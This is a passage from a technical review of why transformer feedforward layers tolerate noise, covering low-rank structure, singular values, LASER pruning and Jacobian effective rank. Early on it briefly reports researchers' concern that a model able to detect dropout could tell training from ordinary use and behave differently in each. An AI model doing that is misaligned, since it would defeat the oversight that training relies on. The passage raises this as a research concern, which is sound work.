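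Naming the type of perturbation was much harder. The researchers showed each model a single perturbed sentence and asked whether they had applied dropout or noise. Only Qwen3 32B and Qwen 3.8 27B became more accurate for both types as the strength grew. Even Qwen3 32B answered "dropout" to almost everything, and it correctly named noise only 14.5% of the time at the highest strength. When the labels were the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", which it chose about equally often by default, it identified noise correctly 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. Most of the other models could learn the distinction from a few labelled examples in the prompt, and three models passed 75% accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near chance.

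The result limits how far the explanations can go, because a model could not detect random noise if some mechanism removed it entirely or if later layers ignored every direction it touches. Whatever protects the answers must therefore let part of the disturbance through, at least when it reaches many layers. The LawZero researchers are more concerned that a model able to recognise dropout, which some developers still use during training, might be able to tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each.

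## The view that feedforward layers use only a few directions

A feedforward layer in a current model takes in a vector of several thousand numbers, but it may respond strongly to only a small subspace of its possible inputs. Its output may also stay within a small subspace. If so, random noise falls mostly in directions that hardly affect the result. The robustness of single layers would then follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, without any special mechanism.

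Different researchers hold different parts of this view. Its central argument goes back at least to *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018), which showed that trained matrices in image classifiers stretch real inputs much more than random noise. *The Truth Is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2024) found that language models can answer factual questions using only a few directions of some late feedforward matrices. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible cause, which is that training changes the weights of small networks mostly inside a small, fixed subspace.

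Interpretability researchers also make the geometric argument informally about the residual stream. A small random vector is nearly at right angles to any particular direction that later layers respond to, so it hardly changes what they compute. This would hold even if a model used more directions than it has dimensions, because the noise would still change each one only slightly. The view discussed here is the stronger claim that there are far fewer important directions than dimensions.

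### Noise in a layer's input

Suppose a layer's input has d dimensions and the layer responds to only k perpendicular directions among them. Isotropic noise of length r has d components whose squares add up to r². No direction is special, so each squared component has the same expected value, r²/d. The layer responds to k of them, so the part of the noise that affects it has

effective length ≈ r √(k/d).

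The table gives this share for a model with d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B. For small noise, KL divergence grows with the square of the noise's size, so its share is k/d.

| Directions that matter (k) | Share of the noise's length | Share of the KL divergence, for small noise |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 10% | 1% |
| 410 | 32% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 25% |
| 2,048 | 71% | 50% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 100% |

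Because of the square root, the explanation works only if k is small. A layer that ignores half of all directions still receives 71% of the noise's length. With k = 41, the layer would tolerate noise ten times as long as a layer that responds to every direction. Different random draws would also have similar effects, since about two in three would leave between 9% and 11% of the length. One count from activations is much higher. In the blog post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) put the number of directions that Llama 3 8B needs for one short text at 1,886, which would leave 68% of the length.

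The formula also leaves out the signal. A small subspace helps against activation noise only if real activations concentrate in it. If an activation x is spread evenly over all d directions, only a share √(k/d) of its length lies in the k directions, the same share as for the noise, so the ratio of noise to signal doesn't change. With k = 41 and noise half as long as the activation, the layer receives noise at 5% of the signal if the activation lies entirely within the 41 directions, and at 50% if it is spread evenly.

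Noise with no component along the k directions can still change the output, because the layer normalises its input. If the noise is as long as the activation, normalisation shrinks the signal to 71% of its usual size. A ReLU feedforward layer without bias terms would then give 71% of its usual output. A gated layer with a ReLU gate would give half, because it multiplies two terms that each shrink to 71%.

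Noise added only to the input of one feedforward layer tests that layer, but noise added to the residual stream reaches every later layer and the final output matrix, so k has to count every direction that any of them uses. If 20 later layers each responded to a different set of 41 directions, together they would respond to 820, and 45% of the noise's length would lie within the space they span.

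### Noise in a layer's weights

Weight noise works differently. Let W be a weight matrix that takes an input of n numbers, and E a matrix of independent random numbers with the same spread everywhere. The error in the output is Ex, and its typical length is

‖Ex‖ ≈ ‖E‖ ‖x‖ / √n,

where ‖E‖ is the length of the whole matrix written as one list. The direction of x does not appear in this formula. Even if W responds to a single input direction and maps all others to zero, E responds to all of them equally, and the error is just as large. A small input subspace alone therefore protects nothing.

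Protection has to come from the other side of the comparison, the size of the correct output. For an input in a random direction, the same reasoning gives a typical output length of ‖W‖ ‖x‖ / √n. Let g be the factor by which W stretches a real input more than this average:

g = ‖Wx‖ √n / (‖W‖ ‖x‖).

Dividing the error by the output then gives

relative error = (‖E‖ / ‖W‖) / g.

Adding random noise with half the Frobenius norm of W causes a 10% error in the output if W stretches real inputs five times as much as it stretches random inputs on average. The error is 50% if W stretches both equally, and it is as large as the output if W stretches real inputs half as much as random ones.

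The earlier matrix has singular values 10, 1 and 1. Adding noise at 50% of the matrix's length produces an error of about 2.9 for an input of length 1 in any direction. An input along the first direction gives an output of length 10, so the error is 29% of the output. An input along either of the other two gives an output of length 1, so the error is almost three times as large as the output.

The largest possible value of g is √(n / stable rank), which an input reaches when it lies along the top singular direction. With n = 4,096, g can reach 5 only if the stable rank is at most about 164. If W stretches k directions equally, ignores the others, and real inputs lie entirely within those k, then g = √(n/k), which is 10 for k = 41 and 1.4 for k = 2,048. The same square root appears for activation noise because that noise misses the directions that matter, whereas here the noise stays the same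 size and the correct output grows because W concentrates its stretching on a few directions.

If g is close to 1, the explanation works only if later layers ignore most of the directions in which the error can point. The vector Ex spreads evenly over all output directions, which are the directions of the residual stream when W is the last matrix of the feedforward layer. If later layers respond to only k of these d directions, the effective error is multiplied by √(k/d). This reduction multiplies with the one from stretching. With 50% noise, a stretching factor of 2 and later layers that respond to 1,024 of 4,096 directions, the effective error is 12.5%, provided the layer's normal output lies within those 1,024.

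The noise E does not change between tokens, so if a layer's inputs share a large constant part, the noise adds the same vector at every token. Later layers then receive a fixed offset instead of errors that vary and partly cancel.

Replacing W entirely with random numbers of the same spread gives an output of length ‖Wx‖/g. With g = 5, this output is 20% of the normal length and unrelated to the normal output, so re-randomising W amounts to deleting its output and adding a little noise. The few-directions view can explain why a model survives noise added to the trained weights, but not why it survives losing the layer.

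### The noise-stability argument from image classifiers

Arora and colleagues wanted to know why networks with far more weights than training examples still classify new images correctly. If someone can compress a network into far fewer numbers and keep nearly the same outputs, statistical theory guarantees that the compressed version will do well on new data. Compressing a layer's matrix introduces an error, so the argument works only for networks that tolerate errors in their layers.

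They defined the noise sensitivity of a mapping M at an input x as the average of

‖M(x + ‖x‖η) − M(x)‖² / ‖M(x)‖²

over Gaussian noise η. For a matrix this works out exactly to ‖M‖² ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖², which is n/g² in the notation above. It can never be smaller than the stable rank, because no input is stretched by more than the largest singular value. A matrix that tolerates noise must therefore have a low stable rank, but a low stable rank does not guarantee tolerance. It helps only inputs that lie along the strongly stretched directions. That may be one reason why Mason-Williams and colleagues, who computed stable rank from the weights alone, could not predict which layers survive replacement.

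Arora and colleagues called the smallest value of ‖Ax‖ / (‖A‖ ‖x‖) over the training inputs a layer's cushion, where A is the layer's matrix and x the vector it multiplies. It equals g/√n for the least favourable input. They defined a similar quantity, the interlayer cushion, for the Jacobian J that carries a layer's output to a later layer. Their compression method replaces A by an average of k random matrices of +1s and −1s, each multiplied by its overlap with A, and the resulting error behaves much like Gaussian noise. Suppose it replaces one layer's matrix by Â, and the same ReLU units stay switched on. For a suitable accuracy setting ε, the change in the network's output is then at most ε ‖A‖ ‖J‖ ‖x‖. Dividing by the original output gives

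relative change ≤ ε / (layer cushion × interlayer cushion).

This comes close to a formal account of single-layer robustness. It includes both protections, since the matrix stretches real inputs and later layers respond more strongly to real signals than to random ones.

Their main test network was VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 weight layers, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. When they added Gaussian noise at 10% of the length of one layer's input, the relative error fell quickly through the layers above. The trained network had a much larger layer cushion than a random one, especially from the eighth layer on. The interlayer cushion and their other measures were favourable in both networks and differed less. So in this network, training added robustness mainly by aligning the matrices with their inputs.

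They also trained two copies of a smaller classifier, AlexNet, one on correct labels and one on shuffled labels. Both learned their training images perfectly, but on new images the copy with correct labels reached 77% accuracy and the other 10%, which is chance. The copy with correct labels also had larger layer cushions, so the alignment does not come merely from fitting the training examples.

For four layers of VGG-19 from the ninth on, the bound on the number of effective parameters was 1–3% of the actual number. For two earlier layers, the fourth and sixth, it was several times larger than the actual number, which means the method could not compress them at all. These figures ignore constants and depth-dependent factors, so they give only a rough ordering. Language models show a similar ordering, with early layers the least tolerant of random perturbations.

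Several steps of the argument don't carry over directly to language models, because VGG-19 has no residual stream, attention or gates. In a gated layer, noise in W_up reaches the output only through entries whose gate is open, and noise in W_gate changes the gates themselves, so a single stretching factor does not describe the layer.

### Cutting feedforward matrices to a few components

Sharma and colleagues tested language models more directly. Their method, LASER, takes one matrix, keeps the components with the largest singular values and deletes the rest. The result is closer to the original than any other matrix of the same rank. They did not retrain the models.

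Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, on CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts with one-word answers. Severe cuts to the attention matrices had little effect on performance. Cuts to the feedforward matrices raised the loss on the task in early layers but lowered it from about layer 20. The best single cut raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1%. It kept 1% of the components of the last layer's input matrix, or about 41 of 4,096, although another passage in the paper gives the remaining rank as 4.

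If 41 components are enough, that would seem to support the view that feedforward layers use only a few directions. LASER's improvements came mostly on facts that appear rarely in the training text. On many prompts about these facts, the full model had answered with a common word such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the components that LASER deletes, the model gave either common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another city. They suggest that the components LASER keeps and those it deletes point to conflicting answers, and that this conflict leads the full model to output a common word. On this reading, the small components are noise from training.

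Some of their other results weaken that reading. Deleting the layer's matrix entirely could also improve performance on the task, though by less than the low-rank version did. In that case, part of the low-rank version's gain comes from removing something that hurt the model on this kind of question, so at most part of the gain is evidence that 41 directions perform the layer's function. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero in late feedforward matrices, a method that ignores singular directions, improved accuracy in a similar way.

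The gain also depended on the model and the task. For each combination, Sharma and colleagues searched over layers, matrices and seven degrees of reduction on a fifth of the questions, then reported how the best setting performed on the rest. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on CounterFact rose from 35.6% to 37.6% with 5% of the components left. For RoBERTa, an older 12-layer model, the best settings mostly kept 40–90%. These best cases show how far a well-chosen matrix can be cut, but are weak evidence about a typical one. The best layer also differed between tasks, so a layer might need few directions for each task and many for all of them together.

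Results on ordinary text support this view less than results on factual questions do. Perplexity on GPT-J's own type of training text rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after cuts to feedforward input matrices and to 4.9 after cuts to output matrices. These increases of about 0.04 and 0.02 nats per token are small, but removing pure noise should not increase the loss. In a task that asks for the gender of a person in a short biography, cuts raised GPT-J's accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5% but also raised its loss from 3.86 to 4.20. The last layers of a model help to set how confident its predictions are, so a cut there can favour the right answer and still make the probabilities worse.

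Low-rank surgery also differs from adding random noise. In the modified model, the matrix maps noise outside the 41 directions to zero. The unmodified model still has the other 4,055 components. Suppose the 41 components have a singular value of 10 and the rest have a singular value of 1. When the input is isotropic noise, the small components then contribute about half of the output's squared length, because there are so many of them. For an input within the 41 directions, g is about 7, compared with 10 without the small components. Sharma and colleagues found that the matrices that benefit from LASER have an effective rank well above the rank it keeps, so the real matrices have a sizeable remainder of this kind.

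### Removing the smallest components

In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, the 410-million-weight version of Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each matrix's singular values with those expected of a purely random matrix. For a random matrix of size m × n, with m no larger than n and entries of standard deviation σ, nearly all singular values lie between

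σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n (1 + √(m/n)).

In the older feedforward layer, the longer side of the input matrix is typically four times the shorter, so the singular values of a random input matrix range from 0.5 to 1.5 times the typical value σ√n. Its stretching factor g therefore cannot exceed about 1.5. A factor of 5 requires singular values far outside this range, which only training could produce.

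Staats and colleagues found such outliers in Pythia's feedforward matrices, which had singular values both above and below the range expected for a random matrix. In Llama, the gate and up matrices showed the same pattern, but the down matrix had no small outliers. The attention output matrices were close to random.

The team compared each singular direction on the input side with the main directions in which the layer's activations vary, and recorded the best match. In the tenth layer of BERT, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for outliers with both large and small singular values, while chance would give a best match of roughly 0.13 in 768 dimensions. Directions with ordinary singular values matched much less well. In Pythia, the large-value directions had begun to align with the activations after 1,000 training steps, but the small-value directions did so only late in the 143,000 steps of training.

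The team then sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups and deleted one group at a time, from all layers at once. Deleting the largest tenth always raised Pythia's perplexity the most. In the two feedforward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth raised it more than deleting a tenth from the middle. The smallest components of a feedforward matrix therefore carry information that the middle ones lack.

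A component's contribution to the output is its singular value times the length of the input along its direction. If activations are ten times as long in one direction as in another, a singular value a tenth as large gives the first direction the same contribution. Staats and colleagues explain the small values as a learned weighting. Training can lower one singular value relative to the others to reduce that direction's effect on the output, so a small value can still hold useful information.

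This makes a layer vulnerable to weight noise. Suppose its activations are large along one direction, and it has learned to stretch that direction by only a tenth of the average factor. Noise with 50% of the weight matrix's norm stretches the direction by half the average factor, five times as much as the trained weights do, so the large input is no longer suppressed. Deleting the matrix's component along that direction is a much milder change, because it only reduces a small factor to zero.

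The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Sharma and colleagues removed the small components from one matrix in one late layer and scored answers to factual questions, while Staats and colleagues removed them from every layer and measured perplexity. Their perplexity results agree, since LASER also made perplexity slightly worse. They disagree about what to call the small components, and "noise" is too strong a word if removing them reliably makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

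Staats and colleagues offer their own reconciliation, based on fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes/no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through these directions, and that LASER could remove them safely because it involves no fine-tuning. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Fine-tuning can repair the damage from an earlier removal, so an unchanged final score does not show that the components were unimportant. Pythia's perplexity also rose after a similar removal without any fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues also warn that compressing a model after developers have trained it to behave safely could undo some of that training, and this warning holds even if their conclusion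 is wrong.

A 2026 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes another way part of a matrix can be useless or harmful. A model that packs many features into a residual stream of limited size may develop interference weights, which connect features that never occur together or slightly disturb the output. Removing these weights would help or do nothing, much as in LASER. But interference comes from using many overlapping directions, so this explanation fits a crowded residual stream better than layers that use only a small subspace.

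### Why training might concentrate weights in few directions

If trained feedforward matrices depend on only a few directions, the way gradients add up during training may explain why. Each training step changes a matrix by subtracting a small multiple of the gradient, the matrix of derivatives of the loss. If the gradients at different steps all lie in the same few directions, their sum does too, so the total change has low rank however long training lasts. *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (2025) found that language model matrices whose gradients settled into a stable subspace came closer to low rank, and that the degree differed between the parts of a model. The paper therefore recommends compressing some matrices strongly and leaving others alone. Fine-tuning only the low-rank matrices sometimes did better than fine-tuning everything.

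Because of this unevenness, the few-directions view may hold for one matrix in a layer and fail for the next. A single figure for "the model's rank" would hide this difference.

In *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026), Mokhtari, Haddadi and Rezaii collect three theoretical reasons to expect low rank. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training, pushes the average stable rank of a network's layers down, and more strongly as the penalty grows. Depth has a similar effect before training begins, because multiplying random matrices together never increases the effective rank of the product. There is also a process in which large singular values outgrow small ones. In a stack of K linear layers, the relative growth rate of a singular value s of their product is proportional to

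s^(1 − 2/K).

With K = 4, a singular value four times as large as another grows twice as fast in relative terms.

These results are for plain or purely linear networks, and they apply less strongly to transformers. A feedforward layer of the older type has two matrices, so K = 2, the exponent is zero, and large values gain no advantage. The residual stream adds each layer's output to its input, so the network does not simply multiply the layers' matrices together, and the argument from depth does not apply without changes.

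Xu and colleagues prove a result for nonlinear networks with smooth activation functions like those in language models. Older GPT models use GELU, and Llama and Qwen use SiLU. In their first experiment, a network sorted 32-dimensional inputs into K = 4 classes. With a smooth activation function, the 24 middle singular directions of the first layer's weights hardly moved in training, and the change concentrated in the remaining 2K = 8. With ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, the middle directions moved noticeably more.

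Their theorem covers two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns. After a fixed rotation that depends only on the starting weights and the first gradient, the weight matrix divides into four blocks. The learning goes mainly into one block with 2K columns. In the others, the change at each step, relative to their size, is at most of the order of

η √(s₁² A² / p + s²_{K+1}).

Here η is the step size, p = d − 2K is the number of leftover directions, s₁ and s_{K+1} are singular values of the current gradient, and A measures how far the gradient's main directions have turned since the start. The bound is small as long as the gradient has only K sizeable directions and these have turned only slightly.

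In experiments, the pattern held for deeper networks trained with several common methods. Xu and colleagues also built networks that had low rank from the beginning. When initialized in the right subspaces, these networks classified photographs of clothing and everyday objects nearly as well as full-rank ones.

The main obstacle to applying this theory to language models is that the number of important directions is twice the number of outputs. The theorem requires the number of outputs, K, to be less than half the number of dimensions, d. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 possible output tokens, so it fails this condition by a wide margin. An argument for language models would have to show that the gradients reaching a feedforward layer lie in a few directions for some other reason.

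The theorem also assumes whitened inputs, which vary equally in every direction. The average stretching factor g is then exactly 1, because the inputs don't lie disproportionately along the directions the matrix stretches most. A matrix could therefore learn entirely within eight directions and still get no protection from weight noise. Xu and colleagues saw similar training behaviour with inputs that were not whitened, so the low rank may not depend on this assumption. Robustness, though, requires inputs that lie disproportionately along the directions that training strengthened. The overlaps that Staats and colleagues measured in Pythia and Llama suggest that this happens, although they show which directions the activations vary in, not how much of an activation's length lies along them.

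## How many directions models use, measured from activations and derivatives

The singular values of a weight matrix show which directions it can stretch, but not how many of them a model needs when it runs. Some researchers have estimated the number a model needs by removing directions from the residual stream until the predictions get worse. Others have computed Jacobians and counted the directions in which a small change to the input changes the output. For models with about 4,000 dimensions, the estimates range from fewer than ten to nearly all of them.

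### Removing directions until a text becomes less likely

In the 2024 experiment on Llama 3 8B, tailcalled looked for the directions that the model needs to produce one particular text. The model has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the text, record the vectors for every token at every layer, and stack them as the rows of a matrix M.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of M. This gives 4,096 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the recorded vectors they account for.
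3. Run the model on the same text again, but keep only the part of each layer's output that lies in the first n directions. In symbols, x_next = x + f(x)P_n, where P_n is the projection onto those directions.
4. Use binary search to find the n at which the altered model gives the text the same probability as the original model did.

A prompt about the meaning of life and the model's repetitive continuation, about 70 tokens in all, together needed 1,886 directions, or 46% of the total. A list of English words with French translations needed 2,518, a message congratulating a team needed 2,696, and a passage on relativity needed 3,329, or 81%.

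The 1,886 directions captured some information about the text's subject. With no prompt, the original model mostly wrote maths questions, whereas the restricted model wrote about being happy. Its sentences were broken because the procedure preserves only the probability of one fixed text.

The four subspaces shared only about as many directions as random subspaces would, although the author expected them to share a core of directions for general skills such as grammar. Two random subspaces with n₁ and n₂ directions overlap by about n₁n₂/4,096 directions, which is about 1,533 for the texts on happiness and relativity. The measured overlaps between the four texts matched this formula to within about 1%.

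To see whether any directions were used only for certain subjects, tailcalled repeated the procedure on 1,291 texts that the model had written without a prompt. The most-used direction was in the subspaces of nearly all the texts, and the least-used was in about half. The author concluded that the model has no directions reserved for particular subjects.

That range is wider than chance would give. The first four texts used 64% of the space on average. If every text had used a random 64%, about 61% to 67% of the texts would have used each direction. Some directions are therefore shared by more texts than others, though these texts were mostly maths, which may have increased the sharing.

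The author calls the work a null result and suggests three explanations. The model may pack so many features into the stream that it uses every available direction. It may rely on general methods that apply to all texts. Or the procedure may hide a simpler pattern by pooling all the layers. Pooling seriously weakens any conclusion about single layers, because if each of the 32 layers wrote into only 100 directions of its own, the pooled count would still be 3,200.

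The procedure also removes directions in order of singular value rather than importance to the prediction. With a better order, fewer directions might be enough, so 1,886 is an upper limit for that text. The author acknowledges this problem, describes the project as a few days' work by a beginner, and says KL divergence might have been a better criterion than probability.

Later work supports the warning about ordering. A model's activations can vary mostly along a few directions while the model depends on thousands. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 directions held 40–90% of the variation in the residual streams of six models with roughly 5,000 dimensions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that next-token prediction in six models required 70–90% of the stream's width, with no sharp boundary between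 useful and useless directions. How much the activations varied along a direction did not predict whether the model needed it.

### Chaining the Jacobians of all the layers

By the chain rule, the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the stream entering layer ℓ is the product of the Jacobians of the layers in between:

P_ℓ = J_last ⋯ J_{ℓ+1} J_ℓ.

The effective rank of P_ℓ estimates how many directions matter for a disturbance that enters at layer ℓ. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes it for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

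The effective rank was 6.7 across all 32 layers of Llama, so about 7 of the 4,096 directions dominate. It was 5.9 across Gemma's 42 layers. The effective rank is higher for perturbations that enter at later layers, and reached about 436 for Llama's last layer alone.

Small differences in how much each layer stretches a direction can compound when the layers' matrices are multiplied. If each of 32 layers stretched the same direction 30% more than the others, together they would stretch it about 4,400 times as much as the rest. In Llama, however, the main output directions of one layer overlapped the main input directions of the next no more than expected by chance. Rank fell most steeply in the early layers, which strongly amplify a few directions.

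OLMo's developers publish its random starting weights, so Fernando and Guitchounts could check whether this narrowing comes from the architecture or from training. The untrained chain had an effective rank of about 326 and the trained one about 42, so the narrowing comes mostly from training.

The size of the change is uncertain because the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values of each product, which capped the effective rank at 512. The true value for the untrained chain is probably much higher than 326. The calculation for the untrained last layer kept all the singular values and gave an effective rank of about 4,006. The figure of 7 for Llama is more reliable, since a few large values dominate that spectrum and the discarded ones probably add little.

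A second limitation is that the researchers passed each passage's last token through every layer by itself, so attention had no other tokens to act on. The chained Jacobian therefore leaves out any effect that a disturbance has through other tokens.

### Removing the non-normal part

Fernando and Guitchounts then looked for the property of the Jacobians that causes the narrowing. A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales the directions it does not turn. A matrix is normal if those directions are perpendicular, and its singular values are then the sizes of its eigenvalues. A non-normal matrix can stretch some inputs by far more than the size of any of its eigenvalues.

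Both eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) are 1, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so its effective rank is almost exactly 1. Changing the 10 to 0 leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but raises the effective rank to 2.

Fernando and Guitchounts made the same kind of change to real Jacobians, which they first averaged over the 1,000 passages. They wrote each layer's average Jacobian as

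J = Q(Λ + N)Q*,

where Λ holds the eigenvalues on its diagonal, N has entries only above the diagonal, like the 10 in the example, and Q is a change to another set of perpendicular axes (with complex numbers, since most of the eigenvalues are complex). They multiplied N by a factor c, chained the altered matrices and recomputed the effective rank.

| Model | N removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | N doubled (c = 2) |
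|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Changing c made almost no difference in the untrained OLMo. The trained OLMo's value is 55.5 here and 42 in the main measurement, so differences of that size probably come from the method of calculation.

The arrangement of N matters more than its size. When the researchers replaced N with random numbers of the same total size, the effective rank was 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. When they instead kept Λ and N but gave each layer randomly chosen axes, the effective rank rose to only 16.5 in Llama but to 305 in OLMo. The narrowing in OLMo therefore depends on how the axes of different layers relate to each other, while Llama keeps most of its narrowing without that relation.

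Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that removing the non-normal part largely eliminates the bottleneck. This is convincing for OLMo, where the count returned to about the untrained value. But in Llama, an effective rank of 45 is still only about 1% of the dimensions, so the eigenvalues alone account for much of the narrowing. The experiment altered only the chained matrices, so it does not show how a language model with those Jacobians would behave.

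### A low effective rank does not guarantee robustness

If only 7 directions matter, about 4% of the length of random noise lies along them, compared with 68% if 1,886 directions matter. The small count therefore appears to strongly support the few-directions view.

Effective rank does not depend on the overall scale of the singular values, but the average squared change from isotropic noise depends on the sum of their squares. A chain with 7 large singular values can therefore pass on as much noise as one with 4,096 small ones. In the experiment with N, including the non-normal part lowered the effective rank but increased the overall size of the chained Jacobian by several orders of magnitude. Robustness then depends on whether the model's usual signal is also large along the amplified directions.

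Effective rank by itself does not predict the order in which layers fail. Chains that start at early layers have the lowest effective rank, yet models tolerate damage to their early layers least. The comparison is imperfect, because most of the damage experiments deleted layers or changed their weights instead of adding small isotropic noise.

### An exact linear map for one input

The lowest counts come from a different kind of Jacobian. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used the fact that most of a transformer's nonlinear steps multiply a vector by something that depends on the input, such as a gate, an attention weight or a normalisation factor. He held those multipliers at the values they took for one particular input. What remains is linear, so the predicted output vector y is a sum of matrices applied to the vectors x_i of the input tokens:

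y = Σ J⁺_i x_i.

J⁺, called the detached Jacobian, reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, while the ordinary Jacobian applied to the same vectors did not.

The activation function f(x) = x · sigmoid(x) shows how the detached Jacobian differs from the ordinary one. At x = 2 the gate, sigmoid(x), is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The detached Jacobian describes how the model computed that output. It holds the gate fixed, which gives the map 0.881x and reproduces the output exactly at x = 2. The ordinary Jacobian describes how the output responds to a small change in x. It equals 1.091 at x = 2, because a change in x also moves the gate. If x rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, but the fixed-gate map predicts a rise of 0.088.

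Golden measured the stable rank of these maps on 100 short phrases, such as "The final result". For the first token, it averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. A stable rank of 1.06 means one direction accounts for about 94% of the map's squared stretching. For 21 of the phrases, the main output direction in both models corresponded to common next words such as "the", "of" and "is".

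In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), an earlier version of this work, Golden also found that the stable rank of the map from the input to each layer's output fell with depth in Llama 3.2 3B. The stable rank of the maps to the attention and feedforward outputs also fell, apart from a slight rise at layer 3. When he treated each layer as its own map, the dimensionality peaked near the end of the model.

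These results support the idea that a model computes each prediction through very few directions. They are weak evidence about how noise affects the model, because noise changes the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors that the method freezes. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian would be extremely different a short distance from the original input. The phrases were also only a few words long, and longer contexts may give the model more to combine.

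### Feedforward layers at the start of training and afterwards

Most of these counts describe whole layers or the whole model. For the feedforward layer, one can work out the rank of the Jacobian before training begins. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) studied the older design with two matrices, W_in and W_out.

At the start of training, ReLU sets about half of the intermediate numbers to zero, which removes their rows of W_in from the Jacobian. A layer that did not widen its input would lose about half of its input directions. Most ReLU feedforward layers widen the vector about fourfold, so a layer with 4,096 inputs has 16,384 intermediate numbers. About 8,192 stay active, enough to cover all 4,096 input directions.

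To have full rank, a layer must widen its input by a factor of at least 2 with ReLU, about 2.2 with GELU and about 2.6 with SiLU. At exactly the minimum factor, the layer almost loses some directions. With ReLU and fourfold widening, the singular values of the masked input matrix range from about 0.29 to 1.71 times their typical size, so the layer passes on every direction reasonably well.

The second matrix, W_out, prevents a different kind of collapse. With only one matrix, every layer would push the stream towards the same all-positive direction, because ReLU outputs are never negative. In a test with 512 such layers, that direction held essentially all of the representation's squared length. W_out turns each layer's shared part in a different random direction, which lowered the share in one direction to 70% and spread the rest over hundreds of directions.

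A feedforward layer therefore starts training able to respond to every direction, so any later narrowing must come from training. In Everett's other experiments, residual networks whose whole input–output Jacobian started with an effective rank of only 1–2% of the width scored close to chance on an image task, which suggests that networks need some of this breadth to learn.

Everett's comparison of W_in and W_out in trained GPT-2 Medium only partly addresses that. In its 24 feedforward layers, the singular directions of the two matrices aligned about as much as expected by chance, except for roughly the 20 strongest and 20 weakest. These exceptions barely affect a layer's overall effective rank, but a small, heavily used subspace would appear among them.

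Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, computed the effective rank of 10 million output vectors of each type from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They also replaced the vectors with zero, which raises the model's loss, and then restored their singular components, largest first, until 99% of the increase was gone.

| Vectors | Effective rank, as a share of 4,096 | Directions needed to recover 99% of the loss |
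|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | about 60% | 39.1% |
| Feedforward outputs | about 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% |

The difference in effective rank between attention and feedforward outputs also appeared in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank of attention outputs partly to the attention output matrix and partly to overlap between the subspaces of the heads. In their data, feedforward layers write into nearly the whole residual stream, so the idea that layers use a small subspace fits attention far better.

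The 99% criterion is strict for a single layer. If zeroing a layer's feedforward output raises the loss by 0.1 nats, the restored model must come within 0.001 nats of the original. A looser criterion would give a smaller count. Feedforward outputs in the last two layers of Llama had a lower effective rank than those in earlier layers. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that cuts to late feedforward matrices can help on factual questions, though they tested a different model.

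### How 7 and 2,000 can both be right

A feedforward layer's output at one token is a single vector, so counting output directions is meaningful only over a set of tokens. If each token used 7 directions that no other token used, about 585 tokens would fill all 4,096 dimensions. Varied data can therefore produce a high count even when each prediction depends on few directions. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which a test batch with little variety can make a network's representations appear to collapse.

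*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the final step from the residual stream to the token scores involves fewer than 20 effective dimensions on constrained prompts. Some of the dominant directions are probably common to many inputs, because Fernando and Guitchounts still found an effective rank of 7 after averaging each layer's Jacobian over 1,000 passages.

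The number of directions also depends on the counting rule. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last one in each of four models, on text in several languages, code and maths, and fitted power laws to their singular values. A power law falls gradually and has no natural cut-off. The table shows how much the count varies between rules for 4,096 directions if the second singular value is half the first, the third is a third of the first, and so on.

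| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.6 |
| Effective rank with squared singular values | about 5 |
| Singular values of at least 1% of the largest | 100 |
| Effective rank without squaring | about 430 |

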